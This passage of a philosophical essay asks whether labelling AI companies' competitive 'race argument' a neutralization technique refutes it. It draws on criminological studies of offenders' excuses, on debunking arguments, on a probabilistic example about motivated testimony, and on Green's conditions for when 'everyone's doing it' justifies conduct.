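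The interests in the AI debate are unequal, since an AI company may have many billions of dollars at stake and a campaigner only a salary. That is a reason to be more careful with the company's testimony, but it doesn't make the inference to (c) valid, because a claim doesn't become false when more money depends on it.

A critic might also say that the label concerns guilt rather than interests in general. Only people who are doing something wrong have guilt to neutralize, so the label applies to the companies and not to those who want them to stop. But this assumes that the companies are the ones doing wrong.

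### The circularity problem

A person who has broken no norm has nothing to neutralize, whatever words he uses. To apply the label to the race argument, a critic must first know that building the technology is wrong. But if premises 1 to 4 are true, building is the best course available, and the companies will say that taking it is not wrong. The critic therefore has to show that a premise is false, or that the premises, even if true, don't justify building.

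Lewis recommended refuting an argument before explaining why people believe it. Once a critic has refuted the race argument as a justification, the label can help explain why intelligent people believed it. A critic who starts with the label argues in a circle, because they assume that racing is wrong in order to call its defense a neutralization, then use the label to conclude that racing is wrong.

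When a company offers "we have no choice" as an excuse, it grants that the conduct is wrong. The critic then doesn't need to assume this, so circularity is less of a problem. The label "technique of neutralization" may fit, but the excuse could still be a good one, like a hijacked driver's.

Srinivasan describes another circle, in how people explain the source of a belief. She imagines a critic who tells her that she holds feminist views only because of left-wing indoctrination. She would answer that she holds them because she has thought about women's experiences, including her own. The critic would reply that she can call this a better method only by assuming that feminism is true. An AI executive could have the same exchange with a critic who says he believes premise 1 because it suits his company. The executive says he believes it because he has watched rivals catch up. Both explanations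 may be accurate, but people will tend to choose the executive's if they already find premise 1 well supported and the critic's if they doubt it.

Critics have a good reply to the charge of circularity. They can start from the norm that nobody should impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it, without assuming that racing is wrong. Almost everyone accepts this norm, and few people would let a neighbor run any other business with the odds of catastrophe that Amodei has given for AI. AI leaders appear to accept it too, since they treat the danger as something they must answer for.

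The reply shows that critics did not invent a norm to condemn the companies, and that anyone who builds such a technology owes other people a justification. The norm has exceptions, though, so the companies' justification may still be good. Firefighters sometimes light a fire in the path of a wildfire to burn away its fuel. Their fire can escape and destroy the houses of people who never agreed to the risk. Most people still think the firefighters act rightly if the wildfire is coming anyway, it would do more damage than theirs, their own fire reduces the expected damage, and no safer method would work as well. Those conditions are close to premises 1 to 4.

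Much therefore depends on how the critic states the norm. If it forbids imposing any grave risk without consent, the companies break it, but so do the firefighters, and a label that fits both can't show that either acted wrongly. Almost everyone accepts a norm against imposing grave risks without a good enough reason, but to apply it the critic has to show that the companies' reason isn't good enough. Sykes and Matza said that delinquents stretch recognized defenses too far. To accuse the companies of that, a critic needs to know how far the defense properly extends.

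Unlike the companies, the firefighters act under a public authority that gave them the power to set fires and can punish them for misusing it. A neighbor who burned the hillside on his own judgment might be right about the wind, the wildfire and the alternatives, but people could still object that the decision was not his to make. Critics can say the same of a private company that takes risks on everyone's behalf. That objection could hold even if premises 1 to 4 were true, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company feels guilty.

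## The case that neutralizations can be sincere and accurate

Some criminologists who study excuses think their field has judged excuses too harshly. Shadd Maruna, who reviewed five decades of neutralization research with Heith Copes in 2005, argued in 2006 that offenders' excuses are mostly ordinary human behavior. If he is right, a critic who calls the race argument a neutralization may have shown only that AI executives explain themselves the way other people do.

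### Excuses as ordinary behavior

*A fundamental attribution error?* (Maruna and Mann, 2006) discusses treatment programs for offenders, which often try to eliminate excuses. Officials care a great deal about whether an offender "takes responsibility". Kaptein and van Helvoort recommend a similar treatment for people who blame their circumstances. Borrowing a phrase from Maruna and Mann, they say it would "replace externalized accounts with internal, stable, global attributions of cause". A man who says he hit someone because he was drunk and had just lost his job would learn to say that he did it because he is violent.

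Maruna and Mann doubt that this helps. Outside the criminal justice system, people treat excuses as normal and healthy, and even reward them. A guest who blames traffic for being late gets a better welcome than one who says he is late because he is inconsiderate. It is also unclear whether people who make excuses after a crime are more likely to commit another.

Maruna and Mann add the uncontroversial point that behavior often has external causes. The drinking and the lost job may really have contributed to the assault, and a therapist who dismisses them as distortions could miss what might lead to another assault. They would treat excuses partly as information about such risks, and ask offenders to take responsibility for the future more than for the past. They also distinguish good accounts from bad ones, so they don't defend every excuse.

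The title of their article refers to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and to underestimate the effect of their circumstances. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Why We So Often Blame the Person and Not the Situation* (2013) gives the example of a driver who cuts someone off in traffic. The other driver assumes he is rude or incompetent, but he may be in a hurry because his wife has gone into labor.

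A critic of AI companies could commit the fundamental attribution error by explaining the race entirely by the greed or vanity of the people in charge. Different executives with the same rivals and investors might do the same things. But the existence of the bias doesn't show that circumstances explain any particular person's behavior. An executive who tells critics they are making this error has explained their opinion without refuting it, which is also Bulverism, in defense of the companies.

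Excuses are also too common to reveal much about the people who make them. Kaptein and van Helvoort quote a description of them as "universally condemned while being universally used". All 49 convicted identity thieves interviewed for *Accounting for Identity Theft* justified or excused their crimes. Innocent people explain themselves too, so a listener can't tell the guilty from the innocent by whether they offer an explanation.

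People who defend excuses tend to conflate three claims, though the evidence for each is different: that offenders believe their excuses, that the excuses are sometimes true, and that offenders often think of them only after a first offense, so the excuses can't have caused it.

### Whether offenders believe what they say

For *Drug Sellers' Neutralizations of Guiltless Drug Sales*, Dickinson and Jacques (2019) interviewed 63 people who had recently sold illegal drugs, 33 around St. Louis and 30 in the suburbs of Atlanta. Those who sold marijuana, LSD or mushrooms rarely felt guilty about selling them. "I don't believe what I am doing is wrong," said a seller named Justin. When these sellers did feel guilty, it was usually because they might disappoint their parents or had stupidly risked arrest. Some of the St. Louis sellers of heroin, crack or methamphetamine felt guilty about what the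 drugs did to their customers.

Sellers might deny feeling guilty to impress an interviewer. To check, Dickinson and Jacques compared the sellers' answers to direct questions about guilt with the stories they told about their lives. In the stories, many sellers spoke of "drug dealers" as other people, who sold more dangerous drugs or carried guns. Natalie, a marijuana seller whose customer was late paying her, said she was "not your normal like drug dealing guy" because she wasn't going to shoot him over it. Nobody drew this distinction when asked directly about guilt. Dickinson and Jacques infer that the distinction was part of how the sellers saw themselves and that they hadn't made it up for the interview.

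The researchers are more cautious about sellers' answers to direct questions about guilt. Such questions remind a seller that the interviewer may see him as a criminal, so the interviews may have created some of the excuses recorded.

If the marijuana sellers really felt no guilt, they don't fit Sykes and Matza's original theory, in which a delinquent needs an excuse because he accepts the rule he breaks. A seller who thinks the law is wrong has nothing to neutralize. Dickinson and Jacques still call his explanation a neutralization because it protects his self-image and his standing with other people. An executive who sincerely believes building AI is right would count as neutralizing in this wider sense, but so would almost anyone who defends unpopular conduct.

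The wider sense covers excuses for behaving well. Dickinson and Jacques describe the criminologist Volkan Topalli's research on hardened street offenders, who didn't feel guilty about their crimes but used neutralizations to deal with the consequences of showing mercy to a victim. A robber who lets a victim go may need an excuse to give his friends, even though he did the right thing.

The usual reply to evidence of sincerity is that people deceive themselves. Kaptein and van Helvoort cite the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who argue that people can rehearse a lie until they believe it. They also describe laboratory experiments in which people cheated more when they could pass it off as unintentional. They report from Maruna and Copes's 2005 essay that many rapists believed, apparently sincerely but wrongly, that they had used no force, even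 though they had carried a weapon or attacked the victim during a burglary.

Even specialists often find it hard to tell an excuse from self-deception. Friestad (2012), in *Making Sense, Making Good, or Making Meaning?*, notes that researchers have not settled whether sex offenders use cognitive distortions knowingly as excuses or unconsciously to protect themselves from guilt and shame.

Evidence that someone is sincere answers an accusation of lying, but not one of bias. A self-deceived speaker can be more persuasive than a liar because he isn't hiding anything. Kaptein and van Helvoort mention managers at a tobacco company who believed that people had mistaken critics' views about smoking for facts. If those managers were sincere, that may have made them more convincing, but it didn't make cigarettes any less harmful.

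### Whether what they say is true

The claim that excuses are sometimes accurate comes from Maruna and Mann. Kaptein and van Helvoort, like Dickinson and Jacques, draw extensively on the earlier essay by Maruna and Copes, but neither pair attributes that claim to it.

Some of the drug sellers said they sold drugs because they needed the money. Gregory said the hundred or two hundred dollars he made helped him eat and pay his rent. V, who had no college degree and earned the minimum wage, went back to selling "when times get hard". Only the older, poorer sellers in St. Louis gave this excuse. The younger, richer ones, whose parents paid for everything they needed, never did. This is a small test, but if people pleaded necessity whatever their circumstances, some of the richer sellers should have done so too.

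Dickinson and Jacques explain the pattern less generously. They think people choose excuses that will make sense to themselves and their listeners, and a student whose parents pay his bills can't plausibly plead poverty. But a poor student's plea is more plausible partly because he is poor. The need to be plausible keeps excuses fairly close to the facts, at least when the audience knows the facts, but it restrains a company less when it is describing a rival's secret project.

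The test has other limits. The researchers judged the sellers' social class from the sellers' own descriptions of their neighborhoods and their parents' education and jobs. A poor seller may also have had other options, since most of the St. Louis sellers had jobs and only four lived entirely on drug money. Gregory may have needed the money, as he said, without being "forced" to sell drugs to get it.

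An accurate statement can also fail to justify anything. Jarod, who made methamphetamine and sold heroin, said that his customers were adults who came to him and that he "didn't force anybody to do anything". That may all be true, but V had seen customers beg for drugs and make disturbing offers to get them, so the fact that nobody forced them doesn't settle whether it was right to sell to them. Premise 1 of the race argument can likewise be accurate, but it doesn't justify anything when a company offers it alone.

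Several marijuana sellers interviewed in St. Louis compared themselves to bootleggers near the end of Prohibition. They pointed out that more and more states were allowing the drug, and predicted that the law would soon change. Criminologists call this kind of excuse "everybody does it". Missouri legalized recreational marijuana in 2022, ten years after the interviews. The sellers were right about where public opinion was going, although they could still have been wrong to break the law in the meantime.

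None of this shows how often offenders' accounts are true. To find out, researchers would have to compare many accounts with independent records, which Dickinson and Jacques did not try to do. Robert Agnew, a criminologist whom Kaptein and van Helvoort quote, thought that neutralizations give an "often distorted portrayal" of what led to the crime. His view could be right and so could Maruna and Mann's, because a man who really is poor can exaggerate how much his poverty explains his crime.

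### Whether the excuse came before the offense

Sykes and Matza thought that delinquents excuse their offenses in advance. According to Dickinson and Jacques, researchers have found little support for this for first offenses. They count Maruna and Copes among those who think that neutralizations probably follow a first offense and make later ones easier. A boy might steal a car on impulse, excuse the theft the next day because the owner was insured, and find a second theft easier because of that excuse.

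Offenders may not remember whether the justification or the offense came first, so a better method is to question the same young people repeatedly over several years. Dickinson and Jacques cite one such project, Agnew's 1994 study of violence, as an exception that gives Sykes and Matza some support.

Later studies disagree. *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency* (Topalli, Higgins and Copes, 2014) provides the clearest support for Sykes and Matza. It used surveys from a gang-prevention program that covered ages 12 to 16. The young people fell into four stable groups, and the groups that accepted more neutralizations were more delinquent. The paper's statistical model indicated that neutralizing led to delinquency.

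*Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 626 young people in New Hampshire, behavior affected attitudes much more than attitudes affected behavior.

Two other studies suggest that the answer depends on experience, but in opposite directions. For *Longitudinal Study of Relations Between Attitudes and Delinquent Behavior in Adolescents*, Engels, Luijpers and colleagues (2004) interviewed 550 adolescents three times over six years. Attitudes strongly predicted whether those with no record of delinquency would start, but had no influence on whether the others continued. For *Techniques of Neutralization: A Reconceptualization and Empirical Examination*, Minor (1981) surveyed 478 students twice about excuses and about minor deviance, such as fighting and smoking marijuana. Contrary to Minor's expectation, accepting an excuse for a behavior predicted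 it more strongly among students who had already engaged in it.

Ribeaud and Eisner (2015), in *The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression*, studied 1,032 children at about age 11 and again at nearly 14. Children who neutralized more were also more aggressive at the time. But once the researchers accounted for the children's starting levels of both, neither neutralization nor aggression at 11 did much to predict the other at 14. If neutralization and aggression influence each other, they seem to do so over less than two years.

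The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Rebellon and colleagues and Engels and colleagues asked about attitudes toward delinquency, while Minor and Topalli and colleagues asked about excuses. Thomas (2015), in *Revisiting the Role of Delinquent Attitudes on Criminal Behavior*, argues that general questions, such as how wrong it is to steal, miss the exceptions people make, such as for a starving person who steals food. He compared general and specific questions in a survey of 223 high school students and in data on about 1,400 adolescents from the gang-prevention program. The specific questions usually predicted behavior better. This fits Sykes and Matza's theory, in which delinquents condemn stealing in general but make exceptions for themselves. Studies of general attitudes are therefore a weak test of that theory.

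The defenders of excuses are right that an excuse can't cause an offense that came before it, but nobody knows how many excuses come after the offense. The timing also doesn't affect whether an excuse is true. If the boy says the owner of the stolen car was insured, that is true or false regardless of when he thought of it.

The same applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that nobody talked about China when OpenAI began. If they are right, fear of China can't explain why people founded the company, although it might help explain why they kept going. And if Chinese developers became serious rivals only after the founding, honest people would have started to mention them only then.

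### Labels that already imply a mistake

Some techniques, such as the false dilemma, involve a falsehood by definition. So does "distorting the facts", one of Kaptein and van Helvoort's four categories. Their examples include smokers in a 1974 study who said that nobody had really proven that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The evidence was overwhelming by then, but a smoker who said the same thing in 1930 would have been right. A researcher has to know what scientists had established when the smoker made the remark to put it in this category.

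The category also includes an inflated view of one's own abilities. Kaptein and van Helvoort give the example "Whatever the problems, if any, I felt I could handle them". An AI company sounds rather like this when it says it can manage dangers its rivals would mishandle, and premise 3 often depends on such a claim. But a critic who calls the claim an illusion has to show that the company overrates itself, which already tests premise 3, so the label adds nothing to the result.

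Questionnaires have a similar problem. *Assessing the Effect of First-time Police Contact on Internalizing Problems Among Youth*, a study in Zurich, used an 11-item scale of moral neutralization whose headings include "distorting negative impact" and "assuming the worst". Young people rated each statement from fully untrue to fully true. Their ratings show what they believed, but not whether they were mistaken about their own situation. Premise 2 could be described as assuming the worst about rivals, but whether it is a distortion depends on what the rivals are actually like.

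Other labels, such as the appeal to higher loyalties, describe only the kind of reason a person gives. A critic can apply them without checking any facts, but applying them doesn't show whether the reason is a good one. With either sort of label, the critic still has to check the argument.

### Executives and researchers

Most of this evidence comes from adolescents and street offenders, but that alone is no reason to ignore it. In *Catching neutralizations*, Hoekstra, Huisman and van der Schee cite Maruna and Copes for the view that neutralization is particularly important in explaining white-collar crime. Executives can be as sincere and as mistaken as drug sellers. Kaptein and van Helvoort mention a survey of white-collar prisoners in which 21 percent denied any involvement in the wrongdoing that put them in prison. Some were presumably lying, some may have deceived themselves, and a few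 may have been innocent, but the figure doesn't show how many of each there were.

Other parts of the case for excuses apply less well to the race argument. Maruna and Mann defend the explanations people give after a crime, but they think treatment should try to change attitudes that support offending, because researchers have linked those attitudes to further crime. A company that uses the race argument to explain why it must train its next model is giving a reason to continue, so its argument is more like a supportive attitude than an excuse for something in the past. The argument may still be correct, but Maruna and Mann's defense of excuses doesn't help show that it is.

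Sincerity is also weaker evidence of accuracy when people talk about the future. An offender's account is usually about his own life, which he knows better than anyone. If Gregory sincerely said he struggled to pay his rent, he was probably right. An executive who predicts that a rival would be reckless with a lead may be sincere but know little more than his critics do.

It is also harder to say what a company sincerely believes. Gregory was speaking for himself, but several people may work on a company's statement about the race, including lawyers and others who had no part in the decision to build. Some of them may believe it while others don't.

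A researcher who takes a job at an AI company is more like the people in these studies. She might say that if she refused, the company would hire someone just as good. At a company with many qualified applicants, that may well be true. If an equally careful and capable person would otherwise take the job, her decision does little harm, but she also can't claim that taking it makes the technology safer. To meet premise 3 for her own work, she needs a reason to think she would do the job better than her replacement.

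AI companies also differ from Gregory in being partly responsible for the external cause they blame. He didn't set the wages in St. Louis, but each company is part of the competition that the others cite as their reason for hurrying.

Maruna and Mann's advice to treat excuses as information about causes is still useful. If executives are right that their rivals keep them from slowing down, more scrupulous replacements would achieve little, because they would face the same rivals. Legislators who believe the excuse therefore have a reason to pass rules that bind every company.

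## The view that the label lowers trust without refuting

Critics who call the race argument a neutralization may accept that it could be correct and say only that AI companies would make it whether or not it was, so nobody should believe it on their word. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, points out that people get most of their beliefs from what others tell them, and examines the common habit of discounting the word of people who seem biased. Philosophers have asked when such discounting is reasonable, mostly in debates about religion and morality.

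### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief lacks support because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form in two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: a certain process explains why someone believes a claim.
- Epistemic premise: that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
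- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

Someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin is clearly not justified in the belief. Kahane gives the more realistic example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much. A critic could similarly argue that an AI executive believes his company makes the world safer because the belief relieves his guilt. It would relieve his guilt whether or not it was true, so, on this argument, he is not justified in believing it.

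The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because Kahane says that the off-track process must leave no room for anything that does track the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Or suppose an executive felt guilty, looked into his rivals' progress in the hope of feeling better, and found that they were a few months behind. Guilt helped lead him to that belief, but he also has good evidence for it.

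Kahane gives the example of a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the theory were right, the disease might have led Marx to look for good reasons, and those reasons might have kept him convinced. Kahane contrasts this with cases in which an influence that doesn't track the truth also shapes the reasons. He complains that writers in the humanities often guess at the cause of a belief, treat the guess as fact, and then declare the belief discredited. Critics of AI companies can easily do the same, because they seldom have evidence about what keeps an executive convinced.

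In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of remembering that Tom's baby is named Owen and therefore believing that the baby is a boy. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it, so "you just believe that because" is an objection only when the cause is not also a reason. White also doubts, as do some other philosophers, that people must give up a well-supported belief when they learn something that casts doubt on their ability to judge the evidence. If White is right, the executive who checked on his rivals may go on believing what he found, even after someone points out how much it comforts him, though a listener who has not seen his evidence has less to go on.

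### Why undercutting is weaker than rebutting

A successful debunking argument shows that someone is not justified in believing a claim but, as Kahane stresses, it does not show that the claim is false. Philosophers say that it undercuts the belief but does not rebut it. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off, and a tenant learns that it goes off whenever anyone makes toast. This undercuts her reason for thinking there is a fire. To rebut the claim, she would have to look in the kitchen and see no flames. There could still be a fire, so going back to bed without checking could be dangerous.

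Some defenders of reasoning from origins accept this limit. Maarten Boudry, who wrote the Blog of the APA essay on the genetic fallacy, grants that such reasoning is never deductively valid but thinks it is often a good guide. For example, people at a séance rest their hands on a cup, which spells out messages by moving from letter to letter on a Ouija board. Psychologists have found that the participants push the cup with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. Hardly anyone who learned this would still believe that a ghost was moving it. Similarly, if a man says the CIA is tapping his phone, and his friends learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, they will stop taking the claim seriously.

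These examples look like refutations because both claims were very unlikely to begin with. Most people have good reason to doubt that ghosts exist, and the CIA taps few people's phones. The moving cup and the man's word were the only evidence for the claims, and without it the listener has as little reason to believe them as before. If the deluded man were also a fugitive spy, his friends would have reason to think he might be right about the phone tap. Premise 1 of the race argument, that others will build the technology soon whatever the speaker does, resembles the spy's claim more than the ghost story.

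Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a similar position in a 2008 essay, *The Genetic Fallacy*, long before he and Nate Soares criticized the AI companies' talk about China. When a chess computer recommends a move, people trust it because of how the program works, since they can't examine all the possible continuations. If they can assess only the source, they would be foolish to ignore it. Yudkowsky endorses a reader's suggestion to call the proper use of origins "the genetic heuristic".

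He also warns that people find support everywhere for an idea they already have. Someone who discovers that a source is untrustworthy should therefore reconsider everything they learned from it, including ideas that later seemed to be confirmed. But they should not simply adopt the opposite beliefs, because "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". A legislator who first heard about China's progress from lobbyists has reason to reexamine the question, but not to conclude that China is far behind.

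Yudkowsky advises being especially suspicious of such accusations when they target beliefs one already dislikes. That is good advice for opponents of the AI companies, including Yudkowsky himself, when they guess at why researchers bring up China.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make the difference between lowering trust and refuting easier to see. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that premise 1 is true. She then hears it from an AI company, which would assert it with a probability of 95 percent if it were true and 90 percent if it were false.

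Suppose premise 1 is true in 100 of 200 such situations. The company asserts it in 95 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 100. The listener therefore hears it 185 times, and it is true in 95 of them, or about 51 percent, so the company's assertion raises her confidence in the premise by about one percentage point.

Suppose she hears premise 1 from an independent assessor, who would assert it with probability 0.80 if it were true and 0.20 if it were false. Of the 100 times the assessor asserts it, it is true in 80, so she should move to 80 percent. The assessor is less likely than the company to assert premise 1 when it is true, but far less likely to assert it when it is false.

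| Who asserts premise 1 | Probability of asserting it if true | Probability of asserting it if false | Where a listener who began at 50% ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would say it almost regardless | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| An independent assessor | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| A speaker who is equally likely to be like either of them | 0.875 | 0.55 | 61% |
| A speaker more likely to say it when it is false | 0.60 | 0.90 | 40% |

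If the label fits, it justifies treating the company like the speaker in the first row. A listener who had trusted the company as much as she would trust an assessor should lower her confidence from 80 percent to about 51. To go below 50, she would need evidence that the company is anti-reliable, like the speaker in the last row. The company might be anti-reliable if, for example, it talked about rivals mainly when it had none and needed an excuse.

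The third row applies to a listener who isn't sure the label fits. Critics can seldom prove that a company would say the same thing whatever the facts, so a listener might reasonably give the company's word some weight.

The company's silence would be more informative than its assertion. The company would stay silent in 5 of the situations where premise 1 is true and 10 of those where it is false, so a listener who noticed the silence should lower their confidence in the premise to 33 percent. For a similar reason, statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Dario Amodei's concession that being ahead speeds up the field is more persuasive than his claim that Anthropic improves other companies' behavior, although a clever speaker may admit a small fault to seem honest about larger matters.

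Agreement among companies is weak evidence for premise 1. If ten companies like the one in the example each independently decided to assert it, the listener's confidence in it should be only about 63 percent. A single assessor could raise it higher than that. In practice, the companies share a motive and repeat one another, so the figure would be even lower.

Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's related point about evolution, that if people would all have some attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that they all have it is no reason to think it justified. Kahane also cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan on a thought experiment about a machine that could give people any pleasant experience. Philosophers mostly agree that the example refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of those become professional philosophers, so agreement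 in the profession is weaker evidence than it seems. An AI company may filter people in the same way. Researchers who reject the race argument are less likely to apply there and more likely to resign, so most of the staff would probably accept the argument even if it were poor.

### Selected evidence

Companies also offer evidence, and a motivated speaker can mislead people with evidence that is entirely true. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* imagined a drug company whose scientists know that one particular side effect could keep a new pill off the market, so they work hard to show that the pill doesn't cause it. They spend nearly all their effort on that danger and therefore miss another. The commenter would give their research less weight than independent testing, even though the scientists were honest.

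How much less a listener should trust the argument depends on how the speaker chose what to report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten facts bear on whether premise 1 is true. Each fact has a 70 percent chance of pointing toward the premise if it is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. A listener who is 50 percent confident in the premise sees three facts that all support it. If someone picked the three at random, her confidence should rise to about 93 percent. But suppose a company looked through all ten and would have shown her three favorable facts whenever it could find them. Then her confidence should rise only to about 62 percent, because the company could usually have found three even if the premise were false.

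If she then learned that the other seven facts pointed the other way, her confidence should drop to about 3 percent, even though the first three facts would still be true. A listener who suspects a motive should therefore ask both whether each statement is accurate and what the speaker left out. For example, if a company says it has twice delayed a product for safety reasons, she might ask how often it shortened a test to meet a deadline.

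She can also ask people with the opposite motive, such as campaigners for a pause. They will select facts too, but will probably mention some that the company omitted. This helps less when only the company knows the missing facts.

Speakers can also choose the standards by which they judge the facts. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe an experiment in which participants assessed college applicants who had either good school grades and mediocre test scores or the reverse. Participants who scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to say that test scores mattered more when a Black applicant had low scores, and that grades mattered more when he had low grades. Either standard would seem reasonable to someone who saw only one decision. A company could similarly judge rivals by their published safety policies when its own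 policy was strong, and by their conduct when its own policy was weak.

### Can rationalization be reasonable?

People can select evidence this way without knowing it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis define rationalization as a search for reasons in which something with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favor a conclusion and then also biases how they look for reasons and judge them. In their example, Dana buys a newspaper and gets a 20-dollar bill in her change instead of a one. She tells herself that the seller is a fool, that he has sold her wet newspapers, and that everyone keeps the extra money. If she had seen a stranger keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

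Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for spotting such cases. Would Dana have stayed as confident if those reasons had not been available? And would she have found them good enough if she had not wanted the money? They treat the answers as signs, not proof, because even a biased person sometimes finds an excellent reason. Eric Schwitzgebel had made this point earlier in a blog post, *What is "Rationalization"?* (2007), where he says that someone who offers a perfectly sound justification may still be rationalizing. Showing that executives are rationalizing therefore does not show that their reasons are bad.

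Schwitzgebel and Ellis consider two defenses of rationalization: a community of thinkers may benefit from stubborn advocates who keep unpopular ideas alive, and good arguments may survive criticism wherever they came from. They answer that good arguments about moral and philosophical questions are often hard to recognize, especially if many people share a bias. Intelligence doesn't seem to help much, since knowledgeable people have more facts to choose from when defending what they already think.

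They also think that rationalization makes people overconfident and hard to argue with. If Dana's friend persuades her that most people return extra change, she will probably look for another excuse, because her stated reasons were not what convinced her. Accusing people of rationalizing has drawbacks too. The accused usually see more bias in the accuser than in themselves, so each side trusts the other less. The accusation can also be a rationalization for ignoring the accused.

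The psychologist Fiery Cushman takes a kinder view of rationalization in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). He gives the example of an infant who pulls back from a high ledge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has invented a reason for what it did. But the reason is true, because natural selection shaped the instinct in a world where falls were dangerous. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction" and thinks people can learn from their habits and social customs in the same way.

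In a reply published with Cushman's article, the psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argued that rationalization is rare. They pointed to an experiment in which researchers tricked people into believing they had chosen one of two vacation destinations. The participants then liked that destination more, but by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Cushman agreed that such effects are usually small, but answered that the experimenters had made the supposed choice random, so participants could learn little from it.

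Ellis and Schwitzgebel replied that Cushman had left out the typical case, in which someone like Dana rationalizes before acting and might not act without the rationalization. Sykes and Matza also thought neutralization worked this way. Cushman accepted that people rationalize in advance and agreed that self-serving rationalization is common and often harmful, but he distinguished it from a "self-benefitting" kind that improves a person's later reasoning.

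Others questioned whether the benefits have anything to do with truth. Altay and Mercier (2020) say the evidence suggests that people rationalize to protect their reputations, but doesn't show that rationalizing improves their reasoning. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes helps people make better decisions by making their beliefs less accurate. For example, a runner who overrates her chances may train harder. Similarly, if an AI executive's confidence helps him lead his company, that isn't evidence that the company makes AI safer.

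Even if Cushman is right, his theory gives the race argument little support. The infant's instinct to avoid ledges is a good guide because many earlier animals fell off them. Nobody has an instinct about dangerous AI, and no company has learned from a series of AI catastrophes. Executives have habits from ordinary business, such as releasing a product before a competitor can, and these may reflect real knowledge about how to make money. But an executive who rationalized those habits by concluding that building AI first is also safest would be relying on experience of a different problem.

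### When the premises have public support

Boudry writes in a Blog of the APA essay that a belief's history is irrelevant only when the belief has a "rock-solid" independent justification. For example, a student who has the proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore the fact that he was drunk when he learned the theorem, or that he has bet on its truth. None of the race argument's premises has support that strong.

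But Boudry's standard is too strict if it implies that motive matters a lot until the evidence is conclusive. Suppose public comparisons of rival models had already convinced the listener in the worked example that premise 1 was 90 percent likely. Hearing it from the company would raise this to about 90.5 percent. If she then learned that the company was neutralizing, she should go back to 90 percent. The motive makes little difference here, even though the evidence is far from a proof, because she was barely relying on the company.

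Kahane distinguishes whether a belief is justified from whether it could be justified. An executive who believes premise 1 only because it comforts him is not justified, even if there is excellent public evidence for it that he has never read. A legislator who has read that evidence may be justified in believing it. She can ignore why the executive believes premise 1 if she only has to decide whether it is true, but not if she also has to decide whether to trust his judgment about the next model.

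She also needs to know where the public evidence came from. A newspaper, a research institute and a senator may all say that a rival is six months behind, but if they got the estimate from one company, she has a single source with a motive. Counting the reports separately would be like counting the ten companies as ten independent assessors. She should give the reports more weight if the newspaper or the institute tested the rival's model itself.

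Public evidence can't settle some questions. Kahane thinks debunking arguments have most force against beliefs that rest on intuition alone, because nothing else supports them. Premise 2 depends partly on a belief of this kind. Anyone who says the outcome is worse if an authoritarian rival leads has to weigh a loss of freedom against a chance that everyone dies. Evidence about the rival can help estimate how likely each outcome is, but not how bad one is compared with the other. If an executive's judgment of which is worse comes from what suits his company, other people have no reason to adopt it. They still have to decide for themselves how much danger a company may impose on them to prevent something worse.

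## When competitive pressure justifies or excuses harmful conduct

Managers often say that their rivals' conduct forced them to do something they would rather not have done. Sometimes they are right, and philosophers and business ethicists have tried to work out when. The conditions they propose concern how much harm an act does, what else the person could do, and how other people will respond, so the same conditions apply whether or not the speaker is honest.

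### Green's five conditions

The ethicist Ronald Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, sets out conditions under which other people's bad behavior can justify someone in joining them. He means a justification and not an excuse, so a person who meets the conditions deserves no blame. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Refraining would unavoidably harm us or people close to us.
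2. Joining in would do no more harm to others than refraining would do to us.
3. Joining in would not encourage others to behave the same way or worse.
4. Refraining would not lead others to refrain.
5. Refraining would unavoidably lead to greater harm to other people than joining in.

Conditions 1 and 5 give reasons for joining in, one based on harm to oneself and the other on harm to others. The other three conditions limit those reasons. Green calls all five "prima facie" conditions, meaning they support a justification but other considerations can still defeat it.

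Suppose everyone else on a crowded highway is driving ten miles an hour over the limit. If a driver keeps to the limit, she may cause a crash that injures her and other people. If she keeps up with the traffic, she adds little danger and leads nobody else to speed. The others wouldn't slow down if she did. Her speeding seems to meet all five conditions, unless she could move to a slower lane.

The slower lane matters because Green requires the harm to be unavoidable. He says judging this takes "a reasonable and impartial weighing" of the alternatives. Green counts a loss as unavoidable if a company's only way to avoid it is to go out of business. But a company that could adapt at moderate cost doesn't meet condition 1 just because joining in is more profitable.

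Green finds part of this idea in Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* that a person need not act on moral laws when nobody else does and obeying them "procures his own certain ruin". Hobbes thought the exemption ended once the person had enough assurance that others would obey too. A company that really acts under pressure should therefore welcome a binding agreement among its competitors.

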